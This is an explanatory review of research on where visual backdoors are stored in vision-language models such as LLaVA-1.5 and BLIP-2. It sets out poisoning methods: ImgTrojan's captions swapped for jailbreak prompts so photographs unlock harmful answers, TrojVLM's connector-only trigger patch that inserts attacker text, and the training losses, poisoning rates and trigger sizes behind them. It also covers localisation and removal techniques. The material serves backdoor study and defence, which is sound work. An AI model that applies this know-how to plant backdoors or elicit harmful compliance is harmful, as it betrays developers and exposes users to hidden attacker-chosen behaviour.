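# Where visual backdoors reside in vision-language models: vision encoder, projector or language backbone

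## The parts of a vision-language assistant and what it means to locate a backdoor

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a written question and answers in text. Most open models consist of three networks in a row. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a small connector converts those lists into a form the language model can read, and the language model (the "language backbone") writes the answer.

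A backdoor is a hidden behaviour someone plants in a vision-language model during training. The backdoored model responds normally to ordinary images. When an image contains the trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance, the model gives an output the attacker also chose, such as a refusal, a false caption or compliance with a harmful request. Developers run this risk when they fine-tune on images from the web or outside labelling firms, or when they hire a contractor to do the fine-tuning.

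Fine-tuning often changes only the connector, or the connector and the language model. This raises the question of which part contains a visual backdoor, and whether a user could remove it by replacing that part with a clean copy. Two studies can give different answers without contradicting each other, because a backdoor's location can be defined in several ways.

### One image through LLaVA-1.5-7B

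Much of the evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. It is old by the standards of the field, but anyone can download it, and its three parts are easy to separate.

Processing starts when the vision encoder receives a picture of 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder is the image half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It cuts the picture into squares of 14 pixels a side, which gives a 24 by 24 grid, or 576 patches (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). For each patch, LLaVA takes a vector of 1,024 numbers from the encoder's next-to-last layer. The encoder mixes information between patches, so the vector for one corner of the picture can also reflect other parts of it.

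The connector in LLaVA-1.5 is a projector made of two linear layers. It converts each patch vector x separately:

visual token = W₂ · GELU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096, GELU is a smooth function that shrinks negative values toward zero, and W₂ maps the 4,096 numbers to another 4,096. The projector processes each patch separately, so it cannot compare patches. Any computation that depends on how several patches fit together must happen before or after the projector.

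The result is 576 visual tokens, each the same length as the language backbone's word vectors. The backbone is Vicuna-7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional word vectors, according to *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026). It processes the visual tokens, which are its only input from the image, and the question as one sequence, then generates the answer one token at a time.

| Part | What it does | Parameters | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
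|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder (CLIP ViT-L/14) | image → 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers | about 304 million | frozen | frozen |
| Projector | each vector → one visual token of 4,096 numbers | about 21 million | trained | trained |
| Language backbone (Vicuna-7B) | visual tokens and text → answer | about 7 billion | frozen | trained |

Published parameter counts differ. *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) lists 428 million for the encoder and 10 million for the projector. The encoder figure appears to include CLIP's text half, which LLaVA does not use. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) gives 304 million for the image half and 124 million for the text half, in the version of CLIP that takes 224-pixel images. The projector has 20.98 million parameters, counting W₁ (1,024 × 4,096), W₂ (4,096 × 4,096) and the biases, which is about 0.3%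 of the model's weights.

The two training stages go back to the first LLaVA paper, *Visual Instruction Tuning*, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2023). In stage 1 they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector on image-caption pairs, so that the language model, which had been trained only on text, could use the connector's output. In stage 2 they kept the encoder frozen and trained the connector and the language model together on questions and answers about images. LLaVA-1.5 uses 558,000 examples in the first stage and 665,000 in the second. Similar two-stage training is still the standard pipeline, according to *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* by Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), although some recipes unfreeze more of the model in the second stage.

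Most attacks in this literature enter later, when someone adapts the finished model to a new task. *OnceSelect* (2026) updates the whole projector and adapts the language model with LoRA, which trains small additions to the large weight matrices and leaves the originals unchanged. Other developers train only the projector. In both cases, poisoned data cannot alter the encoder because training does not update it.

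### What counts as a backdoor, and how to measure one

Call the image x, the question q and the correct answer y. Write T(x) for the same image with the trigger added, and y* for the target output. A model f has a visual backdoor if

f(x, q) ≈ y  and  f(T(x), q) ≈ y*

for images and questions in general, including ones absent from the training data. The target y* need not be a fixed sentence. It can be the correct answer with an advert on the end, or a description of some other picture.

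The attacker gets there by mixing poisoned examples (T(x), q, y*) into the clean ones. Training then lowers the sum of two average losses, which *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on these models, writes in roughly this form:

average of −log p(y | x, q) over clean examples + λ · average of −log p(y* | T(x), q) over poisoned examples

An attacker who controls only the data is limited to λ = 1 and the ordinary loss, while one who controls the training can raise λ or design a different loss. Neither term is tied to a particular component. Gradient descent reduces the sum by changing whichever weights the developer has left unfrozen, so the choice of what to freeze strongly influences where a backdoor ends up.

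Suppose a developer has 10,000 clean examples and an attacker adds 1,000 more, each with faint noise over the image and a refusal as the answer. The poisoning rate is 10% if poisoned examples are divided by clean ones, as in *ProjLens* (2026), a study of poisoned projectors, and 9.1% if they are divided by the total. After training, the developer tests the model on 200 new images. With the noise added, the model refuses 184 times, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 92%. Without the noise, it refuses once, a rate of 0.5%, and answers 150 of the 200 correctly. A model trained the same way without the poison answers 152 correctly, so the attack lowers clean utility from 76% to 75%, a drop few users would notice.

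That last comparison needs a model fine-tuned in the same way on clean data, because the original model is a poor substitute. In the *BackdoorVLM* experiments, LLaVA's score on CIDEr, a measure of how closely captions match human ones, rose from 106 to about 126 after poisoned fine-tuning. The benchmark paper warns that CIDEr shifts with response format and style, so a gain of that size is weak evidence about whether the poison did harm. ASR also needs a baseline, since the original LLaVA-1.5 had an ASR of 35.6% on harmful requests without any trigger. ASR also counts only finished outputs, so it can miss changes in the model's output probabilities. In one *ProjLens* model, the refusal text became much more probable on clean images than before, but the model still answered normally.

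### Three meanings of "where"

In one sense, a backdoor's location is where it is stored, meaning the weights that differ from those of the clean model. Anyone who has the original files can find these weights by subtracting the original values. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, point out that anyone can expose tampering with a public encoder or language model by comparing it with the released copy. They therefore assume that a careful attacker changes only the connector.

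The difference between two models' weights means little unless one model descends from the other, because two projectors can do the same job with incompatible weights. Gröger and colleagues trained two projectors on the same data from different random starting points. Both worked, with caption scores of about 80, but averaging their weights produced a projector that scored 0.7.

A second sense is recognition, meaning where the difference between triggered and clean images takes a form that later parts of the model act on. This is narrower than asking where the images first differ, which is always in the pixels. In a projector-only attack, the projector receives the image only through a frozen encoder. If the encoder produced the same vectors with and without the trigger, the projector could not produce different outputs for the two images. So whenever such an attack works, the clean encoder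 was already passing on some trace of the trigger, even though the attacker did not change its weights.

The remaining sense of location is production, meaning where the model comes to write the target output instead of the proper answer. In LLaVA the language backbone writes every word, backdoored or not. It may write the target output with its original weights, because visual tokens can steer an answer as well as describe a picture. InstructBLIP, an earlier model in which only the connector was tuned for instruction-following, is a harmless precedent. Liu and colleagues noted that its visual tokens therefore had to signal to a frozen language model whether to answer at length or briefly, and they doubted that the connector had the capacity to do this well. A projector-only backdoor must also steer the language model through visual tokens, but its task is usually simpler because one fixed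 refusal is enough.

When an attack alters only the projector's weights, the backdoor could still be said to reside in any of the model's three parts. The projector contains the altered weights, the encoder extracts the trigger's features from the image, and the unaltered language model generates the target output.

### What published attacks tune

*BackdoorVLM* tabulates ten attacks by the parts that each one trains. Regrouped by component, and with "connector" for what the benchmark calls an adaptor, the overview looks like this:

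| Part tuned | Attack | Trigger | Target | Attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | VL-Trojan | image and text | one concept in place of another | data |
| Connector | CBA | image and text | one concept in place of another | data |
| Connector | MABA | image and text | one concept in place of another | data |
| Connector | TrojVLM | image | extra text in the answer | training |
| Connector | VLOOD | image | extra text in the answer | training |
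| Projector and language backbone | BadVLMDriver | image | a changed driving decision | data |
| Projector and language backbone | Shadowcast | image | one concept in place of another | data |
| Projector and language backbone | ImgTrojan | image | compliance with harmful requests | data |
| All parts | BadToken | image | a swapped concept or added text | training |
| Vision encoder | BadVision | image | the description of a different image | training |

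Half of the ten tune only the connector, and none tunes only the language backbone. In every row, someone chose beforehand which weights could change, so these counts don't show where backdoors tend to settle. Where the attacker controls only the data, the victim in principle makes that choice, and the entry reflects an ordinary fine-tuning recipe.

The three attacks with a combined trigger are also weak evidence about *visual* backdoors. When the *BackdoorVLM* team reran VL-Trojan with a refusal as the target, the text half of the trigger set off the refusal every time and the image half never did. (That rerun tuned the projector and the language model, so it does not reproduce the original connector-only attack.)

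### Training one part alone

The most direct experiment freezes everything except one component, trains that component on poisoned data and measures ASR. A high ASR shows that changing this component is sufficient to store the backdoor, given the other parts as they are. It does not show that the backdoor would form there if other weights were also trained, or that no other component could store it equally well. Sufficiency is easy to achieve in this field. *BackdoorVLM* reports an ASR above 99% for a refusal backdoor planted by training only the encoder, and also when training only the language model.

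A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the poisoning rate may have been too low. The same team used a small image patch as the trigger and left both the projector and the language model unfrozen. Their attack success rate was 0% at a poisoning rate of about 1%, but 99.3% at a poisoning rate of 5%. Someone who tested only the lower rate might have concluded that those parts cannot hold such a backdoor.

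### Undoing one part

The opposite experiment removes something from a backdoored model, most simply by restoring one component's original weights. If ASR collapses, the changes to that component were necessary for the backdoor in that model. The experimenter must also measure clean utility, because a model that can no longer interpret images will also fail to respond to triggers.

A finer version removes only some of the changes. The weight update ΔW is the matrix of weights after fine-tuning minus the matrix before. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites this matrix as a sum of simple terms, so that its effect on an input x becomes

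ΔW x = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

Each term measures how strongly the input points in one direction, v, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, u, to the output. The number σ scales that amount, and the terms are ordered from largest σ to smallest. For LLaVA's second projector layer, ΔW has 16.8 million entries, but a single term takes only 8,193 numbers to specify. If a few terms reproduce most of the update, the update is close to low-rank.

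Researchers can then delete one or a few terms and test whether the backdoor still works. SVD sorts terms by size, not purpose, so a large term may hold the backdoor, the legitimate task or some of both. Low rank is not evidence of tampering either, because a LoRA update of rank 128, the setting in *OnceSelect*, has at most 128 terms per matrix regardless of the training data.

A component can be necessary for an output without being sufficient for it, and vice versa. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with two toy circuits. In the first, the output needs both A and B. Breaking either one destroys the output, but if both are broken, repairing only one doesn't restore it. In the second, either A or B is enough. Repairing one restores the output, but breaking one has no visible effect because the other still works.

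The second circuit is the worrying one for anyone cleaning a model. Suppose full fine-tuning has written one working shortcut into the projector and another into the language model. Undoing the changes to either component alone would leave ASR high, so the tester might wrongly clear both. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified single-block model, that the quantity that makes a component sufficient and the one that makes it necessary are mostly unrelated, and that neither limits the other. The "both needed" pattern also occurs in real backdoors. Yang and colleagues found that deleting a few directions from the weight update brought ASR to near zero, yet keeping only those directions produced a weak attack.

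Activation patching, the subject of Heimersheim and Nanda's paper, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The experimenter saves intermediate vectors from a run on one input, inserts them into a run on another, and observes the output. For a visual backdoor, this could mean moving visual tokens from a triggered image into a run on its clean version. Moving all 576 wouldn't help locate the backdoor, because the language model has no other information about the image and would have to respond as if the trigger were there. It is more informative to move a few tokens at a time, or vectors from particular layers inside the language model.

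### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's intermediate vectors, here to tell triggered images from clean ones. The *ProjLens* probe, for example, is a three-layer network that takes the average of the projector's output tokens as input. If a probe does well on images outside its training set, the vectors at that point in the model contain information that separates triggered images from clean ones.

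A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information it finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that vectors can contain leftover information that no later layer reads, and that a powerful enough probe may score well by fitting noise. One safeguard is a control task, in which the same probe is trained on arbitrary labels; if it learns those too, its accuracy on the real labels means little. Backdoor studies need a further control because a clean encoder may already separate triggered from clean images. They should compare a probe on the poisoned projector with the same probe on a clean projector, since only the difference between the two results could come from the attack.

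Even a sound probe may identify a location where intervention doesn't help. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports such a case in BAGEL, a model that handles both images and text. A probe could read spatial information at one layer, but removing the corresponding direction, or a larger set of directions, had no selective effect on the model's spatial behaviour. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form the classifier cannot extract, and averaging 576 tokens will dilute a trigger that appears in only three or four.

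None of these tests directly shows where a repair will work. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) traced which layer of a text-only language model seemed to carry a fact, then tried to rewrite the fact at various layers. The tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in how well the edits worked, beyond what the choice of layer explained. Backdoors may be easier to deal with than facts, since the defender can sometimes compare the suspect weights with a clean original, but testing that requires attempting the repair.

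## Unfreezing one part at a time: the ImgTrojan experiment

Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made an early direct attempt in *ImgTrojan* to find out which part of a vision-language model stores a backdoor. They planted the same backdoor in LLaVA-1.5-7B several times, training only one part of the model each time, and compared the attack success rates. They concluded that the backdoor sits in the language backbone, probably in its middle or later layers, and that it cannot form in the projector. The final version appeared in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

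The ImgTrojan results show that four language layers are enough to store this backdoor, and that the projector stored it badly or not at all. Projectors may still be able to hold other backdoors, because this attack is unusually hard to fit into one.

### A photograph in place of a jailbreak prompt

A jailbreak prompt is text that gets a language model to answer requests it would normally refuse. ImgTrojan gives a photograph the same effect. The attacker replaces the captions of some images in a training set with a jailbreak prompt, leaving the images unchanged. During fine-tuning, the model receives each image with an instruction to describe it. It learns to respond with the jailbreak prompt to the images whose captions were replaced and with a normal description to the rest.

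After training, the attacker talks to the model in two rounds. They first show it a poisoned image and ask for a description, and the model writes out the jailbreak prompt. They then make a harmful request, which the model processes with the jailbreak prompt already in the conversation. Tao and colleagues also tried a one-round version, in which the attacker sends the image and the harmful request together and the model never writes out the prompt.

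The trigger is the photograph itself, since the attacker adds nothing to it. Most visual backdoors respond to a pattern that works on any picture, but this one responds only to pictures the model memorised.

The training set had 9,198 images with descriptions by OpenAI's GPT-4V. For the location experiment, Tao and colleagues poisoned 92 of them, or 1%. They often write this rate as 0.01, which is easy to confuse with their lowest setting, 0.01%, meaning a single image. They used two jailbreak prompts, called Hypo and Anti. Hypo has the model answer as a fictional character, and Anti has it play the opposite of its usual self. ASR here is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, as judged by ChatGPT, whose verdicts matched human ones about 91% of the time in a manual check.

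### Which parts could learn the attack

The standard version of the attack follows LLaVA's second training stage and updates the projector and all 32 language layers. For comparison, Tao and colleagues trained only the projector, or only the first, middle or last four language layers. The vision encoder stayed frozen in every run, so the experiment does not show whether an encoder could store the backdoor.

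| Part trained | Hypo, two rounds | Anti, two rounds | Hypo, one round | Anti, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector | 8.8% | 22.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| First four language layers | 14.3% | 44.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Middle four language layers | 62.7% | 65.2% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Last four language layers | 31.6% | 44.9% | 15.6% | 17.1% |
| Projector and all language layers | 28.1% | 83.5% | 0.4% | 20.3% |

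These numbers can be compared with three baselines. Without a jailbreak prompt, the original LLaVA gave harmful answers to 21.6% of the requests. After fine-tuning on the same images without poison, the rate was 8.8%. When the attacker typed the jailbreak prompt into the original model, the rate was 69.2% for Hypo and 48.6% for Anti.

With two rounds, every group of language layers scored higher than the projector on both prompts, and the middle group scored highest. Tao and colleagues describe training the middle to last layers as essential to the attack. Their own results make that claim too strong, because on Anti the first four layers did about as well as the last four (44.7% against 44.9%). This kind of test can show only that changing a given part is sufficient for the attack, not that it is essential.

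The middle layers also lose their lead with one round. On Anti, the first and last groups then reached about 17% and the middle group only 5.4%. The middle layers therefore seem well suited to reproducing a memorised text when someone asks for a description, which is a narrower role than containing the backdoor.

### How much the projector learned

For Hypo, the projector-only ASR of 8.8% is the same as that of the model fine-tuned without poison, so the attack apparently added nothing. Anti is harder to judge because its 22.3% is well above the 8.8% of the clean fine-tuned model but almost the same as the original model's 21.6%, and neither baseline is quite right. Projector-only training leaves the language backbone unchanged, while the clean fine-tuning changed it. The paper does not include the proper control, a projector trained alone on clean captions.

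The choice of baseline matters a good deal. Suppose the projector-only model would give harmful answers 8.8% of the time without a jailbreak prompt and 48.6% of the time with Anti in the conversation. Then an ASR of 22.3% would mean that it produced the Anti text for about a third of the poisoned images:

(22.3 − 8.8) / (48.6 − 8.8) ≈ 0.34

With 21.6% as the baseline, the same calculation gives roughly 3%. Both estimates assume that a jailbreak prompt works as well in the model's own reply as in a user's message, which may be false. On another model, Qwen-VL-Chat, Tao and colleagues selected harmful requests for which the typed prompts always worked, but the image attack succeeded only 30.1% of the time with Hypo and 23.1% with Anti. They suspected that the special markers separating the user's turns from the model's were partly responsible. Counting how often each partly trained model wrote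 out the jailbreak prompt would avoid the problem, but the paper reports only the final ASR.

The projector did learn from its training. On BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a caption shares with a reference caption, the original LLaVA scored 1.87. Projector-only training raised the score to 6.12 in the Hypo run and 6.28 in the Anti run, close to the 6.81 of the model fine-tuned without poison. So the projector learned the style of about 9,100 ordinary captions but did not learn most of the 92 poisoned ones.

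The choice of judge adds more uncertainty. Tao and colleagues rescored their main results with Llama-Guard-3-8B, an open safety classifier. It rated 0.9% of the original model's answers as harmful, compared with 21.6% for ChatGPT. For the standard Anti attack, the rates were 44.6% with Llama Guard and 83.5% with ChatGPT. Increasing the number of poisoned images from one to 92 raised the rate from 60.0% to 83.5% with ChatGPT but lowered it from 80.0% to 44.6% with Llama Guard. Only ChatGPT scored the unfreezing runs, so a gap of ten or twenty points between two rows of the table is weak evidence, and the projector's 22.3% on Anti could be mostly false alarms.

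### Why four layers could beat the whole model

On Hypo, training only the middle four layers gave an ASR of 62.7%, more than twice the 28.1% from training the projector and every language layer. This seems paradoxical, since the full run could also change those four layers.

A likely explanation is that the two-round attack has two steps. The model must first write out the jailbreak prompt, and the prompt must then work on the model. Fine-tuning can affect the second step as well as the first. Tao and colleagues typed each jailbreak prompt into the fully trained model that they had poisoned with it, and the results differ sharply from those for the original model:

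| Jailbreak prompt | Typed into the original model | Typed into the fully trained poisoned model | Poisoned image shown to the fully trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypo | 69.2% | 22.4% | 28.1% |
| Anti | 48.6% | 81.2% | 83.5% |

In the fully trained models, the poisoned image works about as well as typing the prompt, so the model probably writes the prompt out nearly every time. Full training limits the Hypo attack by making the model much less susceptible to the Hypo prompt. Training only four layers may have left most of that susceptibility in place, which would explain an ASR of 62.7%, not far below the original model's 69.2%. The middle layers' 65.2% on Anti fits this explanation too, since it lies between the typed prompt's success on the original model and on the fully trained one. Confirming this would require typing both prompts into the models with only four trained layers.

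If the explanation is right, ASR is a poor measure of storage in this experiment, because the fully trained Hypo model scored low even though it had apparently memorised the link between image and text almost perfectly.

By the same reasoning, the projector result is more informative, and it supports Tao and colleagues' view. Training only the projector leaves the language backbone as susceptible to Hypo as before, so an ASR of 8.8% suggests that the model rarely produced the prompt.

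### What made the task hard for a projector

The parts differ greatly in size. One Vicuna-7B layer has about 202 million weights, so four layers have about 810 million, nearly 40 times as many as the projector's 21 million. However, Tao and colleagues used LoRA to save computation, which narrows the gap. For a matrix with m inputs and n outputs, LoRA of rank r trains only r(m + n) numbers. Each Vicuna layer has four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 by 11,008, so applying LoRA to all of them in four layers gives

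4 × r × (4 × 8,192 + 3 × 15,104) = 312,320 r

trainable numbers. That is 40 million at rank 128 and 20 million at rank 64, about the size of the projector. The instructions in the project's code repository, as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *ImgTrojan* listing, mention LoRA settings but give no rank. The language layers may thus have had a large advantage in trainable parameters or almost none. Size cannot explain the differences among the three groups of language layers, which are equally large.

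The choice of trigger probably matters more. A model that responds to a coloured patch can learn one rule for every image, but the 92 poisoned photographs have nothing in common except their captions, so the model has to recognise each one individually. Because the projector handles each image patch separately, a frozen language model would have to do most of the work of combining clues from across a picture. When the language layers are trainable, their attention modules can learn to combine them.

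Even an added pattern can be hard to detect through a frozen encoder. *VL-Trojan* (2024), an attack on the model OpenFlamingo, reports that conventional triggers left the features of poisoned and clean images largely overlapping. It therefore optimises a trigger to separate them. ImgTrojan's poisoned images come from the same collection as the clean ones, so they have no such trigger to distinguish them.

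The target output is also a long text, which is far harder to elicit than a short refusal. With the language backbone frozen, the visual tokens must make the model produce this text even though it has not been trained to do so. If some language layers are trainable, their weights can store the text, and the image only has to trigger it.

Another experiment by Tao and colleagues shows that the target text strongly affects ASR. They kept the image's ordinary caption and attached the jailbreak prompt to it, while training the projector and all language layers as usual. With the caption first, ASR fell from 28.1% to 22.0% for Hypo and from 83.5% to 48.6% for Anti. With the caption last, it fell to 3.7% for Hypo and 17.1% for Anti. These last two figures are below the projector-only results, but they do not show that the language backbone cannot hold a backdoor.

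All the unfreezing runs also used a poisoning rate of 1%, whereas *ProjLens* planted backdoors in the same model by training only the projector, at about ten times that rate. *FreqDoor* (2026), another projector-only attack, takes the opposite view to Tao and colleagues. It argues that a projector captures the trigger more accurately than the language model, where the signal would fade among billions of parameters. But *FreqDoor* offers this as a reason for its design, while the ImgTrojan results are a measured counterexample for at least one kind of trigger.

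### Evidence from text-only models

Research on backdoors in text-only models provides another check on the finding about middle layers. Each layer of a language model contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, investigated which of these modules a backdoor depends on. They began with toy models that had three layers and 338,000 parameters. The training data consisted of strings of positive and negative words, and one version also included neutral words. A trigger word switched the output from positive to negative.

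The main test was mean ablation, which replaces a module's output with its average over inputs that lack the trigger. On triggered inputs, negative words made up 23% or 35% of the ten most likely next words, depending on the toy model. Ablating any one of the three MLPs reduced this share to zero, while ablating the second layer's attention module raised it.

They then repeated the test on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, after fine-tuning it to write toxic text in response to a three-word phrase. The backdoor was weak, with an ASR of 29%. Ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 reduced the ASR to 13–19%, while ablating modules beyond layer 8 had little effect. This suggests that the backdoor resides in the early layers, whereas ImgTrojan's two-round results point to the middle layers.

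Lamparth and Reuel also ran an experiment closer to ImgTrojan's, freezing individual MLPs *during* the poisoned fine-tuning. Freezing the layer 2 MLP lowered ASR from 29% to 14%, as expected from the ablations. But freezing the layer 22 MLP lowered it to 12%, although ablating layers that deep had barely affected the backdoor. They explain that freezing a module changes the course of training, so the backdoor can form in a different place.

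The same problem affects the ImgTrojan comparison, because the fully trained model may store the backdoor outside the middle four layers. Tao and colleagues report no test that undoes the full model's changes one part at a time.

Finer search methods exist for text-only models. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes BkdAttr, which Yu and colleagues developed in 2025. It works on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module. BkdAttr sets the output of one head at a time to zero, measures the average effect on the target output, and combines the most important heads into a "backdoor vector". Adding this vector to the model's activations strengthens the backdoor, while subtracting it suppresses it.

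Results from larger models do not agree on one depth. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) applied activation patching to models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters in which a trigger switches the output language. The trigger's representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through each model, which would be roughly layers 3 to 8 in Vicuna-7B. Many of the attention heads involved also handle the output language in ordinary use, so deleting them would probably damage normal performance.

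Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, found a critical layer much later in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. They disabled single attention heads by making each one attend evenly to all earlier tokens. In layer 18, disabling one head cut the backdoor's ASR by about 40% on average. In another model, poisoned through training on human feedback, the critical layers were 5 and 11. They tested heads and not MLPs, so their results don't contradict those of Lamparth and Reuel. They left vision-language models for future work.

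The critical layers also moved after Lin and colleagues, as the first step of a defence, planted two more backdoors in the Qwen model. The layer most important to the original trigger shifted from 18 to 4, where disabling a single head cut the trigger's ASR by about 94% on average. In the model poisoned through human feedback, disabling heads in layer 5 cut ASR by 97% before the new backdoors were planted, but by only 22% afterwards. A defender who locates a backdoor and then fine-tunes the model further may have to locate it again.

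## Training only the connector: TrojVLM and related attacks

The projector in the ImgTrojan experiment had to memorise 92 unrelated photographs and elicit a long text for each. A connector has a much easier task if the attacker uses one small pattern that works on any picture and one short target phrase. In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) planted such a backdoor by training only the connector. The vision encoder and language model kept their original weights, but the model added the phrase to nearly every caption of an image containing the pattern.

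### The attack on BLIP-2

Their main target was BLIP-2 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), which links a frozen vision encoder to a frozen language model. Its connector, the Q-Former, is a small transformer with 32 learned vectors called queries. Each query gathers information from all of the encoder's patch vectors and from the other queries. A linear layer then turns the 32 resulting vectors into visual tokens, which go before the text. With CLIP's ViT-L/14 as the encoder, the Q-Former condenses 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each into 32 vectors of 768, less than a tenth as many numbers.

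The Q-Former can therefore compare different parts of a picture, which LLaVA's projector cannot. It is also larger, with 188 million parameters against the projector's 21 million. Of those 188 million, 103 to 108 million are trainable once a language model is attached. A backdoor that can be trained into a Q-Former might not be trainable into a projector.

Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the Q-Former on clean data, then on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The trigger was a 20-by-20-pixel patch covering less than 0.8% of the image. They inserted the target text at a random position in each poisoned caption and left the other words unchanged, so the model still had to describe the picture. The target was a word ("banana"), a sentence boasting about the attack, or a web address. The poisoning rate was 10%, apparently of the training set.

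The training objective has two parts:

loss = L(clean) + L(poisoned) − S(clean) − S(poisoned)

L is the usual language-modelling loss. S is the average cosine similarity between the word vector the model predicts and the vector of the correct token. Lyu and colleagues added S because models trained with L alone sometimes produced nonsense or repeated the target text.

These are the results for the boastful sentence, with CIDEr as the captioning score and answer accuracy for the question sets:

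| Dataset | Task | Clean model, clean images | Backdoored model, clean images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | captions | 113.5 | 114.7 | 97.9% |
| Flickr30k | captions | 95.1 | 96.6 | 99.6% |
| COCO | captions | 134.7 | 135.8 | 99.7% |
| OK-VQA | questions | 45.0 | 43.4 | 98.1% |
| VQAv2 | questions | 66.1 | 65.5 | 99.6% |

The small gains on captions probably come from the extra round of training. On the two question sets, the backdoored model never added the sentence to answers about clean images.

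Ordinary training on poisoned data was enough to put this backdoor into the connector, even without the special loss S. When Lyu and colleagues dropped S, ASR on Flickr8k stayed at 97.9%, but the captions of triggered images became worse (CIDEr fell from 114.3 to 108.4).

### Why a frozen language model can be steered

A language model converts each word into a vector before its first layer, but it can also process vectors that match no word. In prompt tuning, developers keep the model's weights fixed and use gradient descent to find a few vectors P that make the model perform a task when placed before the text. They use the same P for every input.

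*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) extended the idea to images by letting a network compute the vectors from the picture. If E is the vision encoder and C the connector, the learned prompt for image x is

P(x) = C(E(x))

*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022) used a single linear layer as the connector and treated its output as a learned prompt. Li and colleagues likewise describe BLIP-2's visual tokens as "soft visual prompts".

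A connector-only backdoor uses the same channel. The altered connector still produces a prompt that leads the language model to describe the image, but when the image contains the trigger, the prompt also leads it to add the target text. During training, the gradient passes backwards through the frozen language model to the connector, so the optimiser can find vectors that make the target text likely. The link between trigger and target is stored entirely in the connector's weights.

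Work on text-only models independently confirms that a frozen language model can be made to produce the attacker's output. *PoisonPrompt* (2023) puts the backdoor in the prompt and leaves the language model unmodified. On LLaMA, two kinds of prompt made of learned vectors reached an ASR of 100% on MNLI, a sentence-comparison task, while a prompt made of real words reached 93.2%. The trigger is part of the text, so the language model has to process it itself. The result therefore doesn't show which part of a vision-language model recognises a trigger in an image.

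The ImgTrojan results suggested that it is harder to get a frozen language model to output long targets. *VL-Trojan* tested targets of one to six words on OpenFlamingo and found that ASR tended to fall as targets got longer.

### Where TrojVLM reads its trigger

Lyu and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last layer of the vision encoder to look for the parts of an image that influence the answer. Grad-CAM combines a layer's activations with the gradients of the output with respect to those activations, and displays the result as a heat map. When a backdoored model received a triggered image, the map highlighted both the regions relevant to the question and the corner containing the trigger. On a clean image, the backdoored model's map resembled a clean model's.

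The encoder was frozen, so it could not have learned to detect the trigger, and its activations for a given picture are identical in the clean and backdoored models. Any difference between the two models' heat maps for that picture must come from the gradients, and ultimately from the connector, the only part with new weights. The encoder already represented the corner patch, and the altered connector made the answer depend on it.

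A second set of heat maps, for the connector's last layer, shows which image regions contribute to each of the 32 visual tokens. In an example with eggs on plates, tokens 14, 23 and 29 concentrated on the plates. Token 8 covered a broad area that included the trigger, though the trigger did not dominate it. This suggests that the trigger reaches the language model inside a token that also carries ordinary content. But this is only one example, and a heat map cannot establish that token 8 causes the target text. Replacing that token with its counterpart from a clean run would test whether it does.

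In the most informative of these analyses, Lyu and colleagues kept only the 1% of image tokens that contained the trigger and set the others to zero. These tokens appear to be the encoder's output vectors, since 1% of the encoder's 257 vectors is two or three, while 1% of the connector's 32 is less than one. ASR remained high. In their example, the model wrote the target sentence followed by a stock description of a man in a white shirt and black pants. With every vector set to zero, it wrote only the stock description.

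So the few vectors at the trigger's location were enough to set off the backdoor. They might not have been, because the encoder mixes information between patches and could have spread the trigger's trace across the whole image. Some of the trace may still have spread. One could test this by zeroing the vectors at the trigger's location, keeping the rest, and checking whether the target sentence still appears.

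### The limit set by a frozen encoder

Because a connector can use only differences that the frozen encoder already expresses, it has to amplify them when they are slight:

‖C(E(T(x))) − C(E(x))‖ ≤ K · ‖E(T(x)) − E(x)‖

T(x) is the image with the trigger, and K is the greatest rate at which the connector's output changes with its input. Training can increase K to amplify the trigger's effect, but the backdoor will also activate on clean images if their encoder outputs vary just as much in the same direction. A good trigger therefore shifts the encoder's output in a consistent way that clean images rarely match.

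TrojVLM's results for different patch sizes are consistent with this. On Flickr8k, ASR was 66.4% for a 5×5-pixel patch, 83.1% for 10×10, 97.9% for 20×20 and 100% for 30×30. A smaller patch presumably leaves a fainter trace in the encoder's output.

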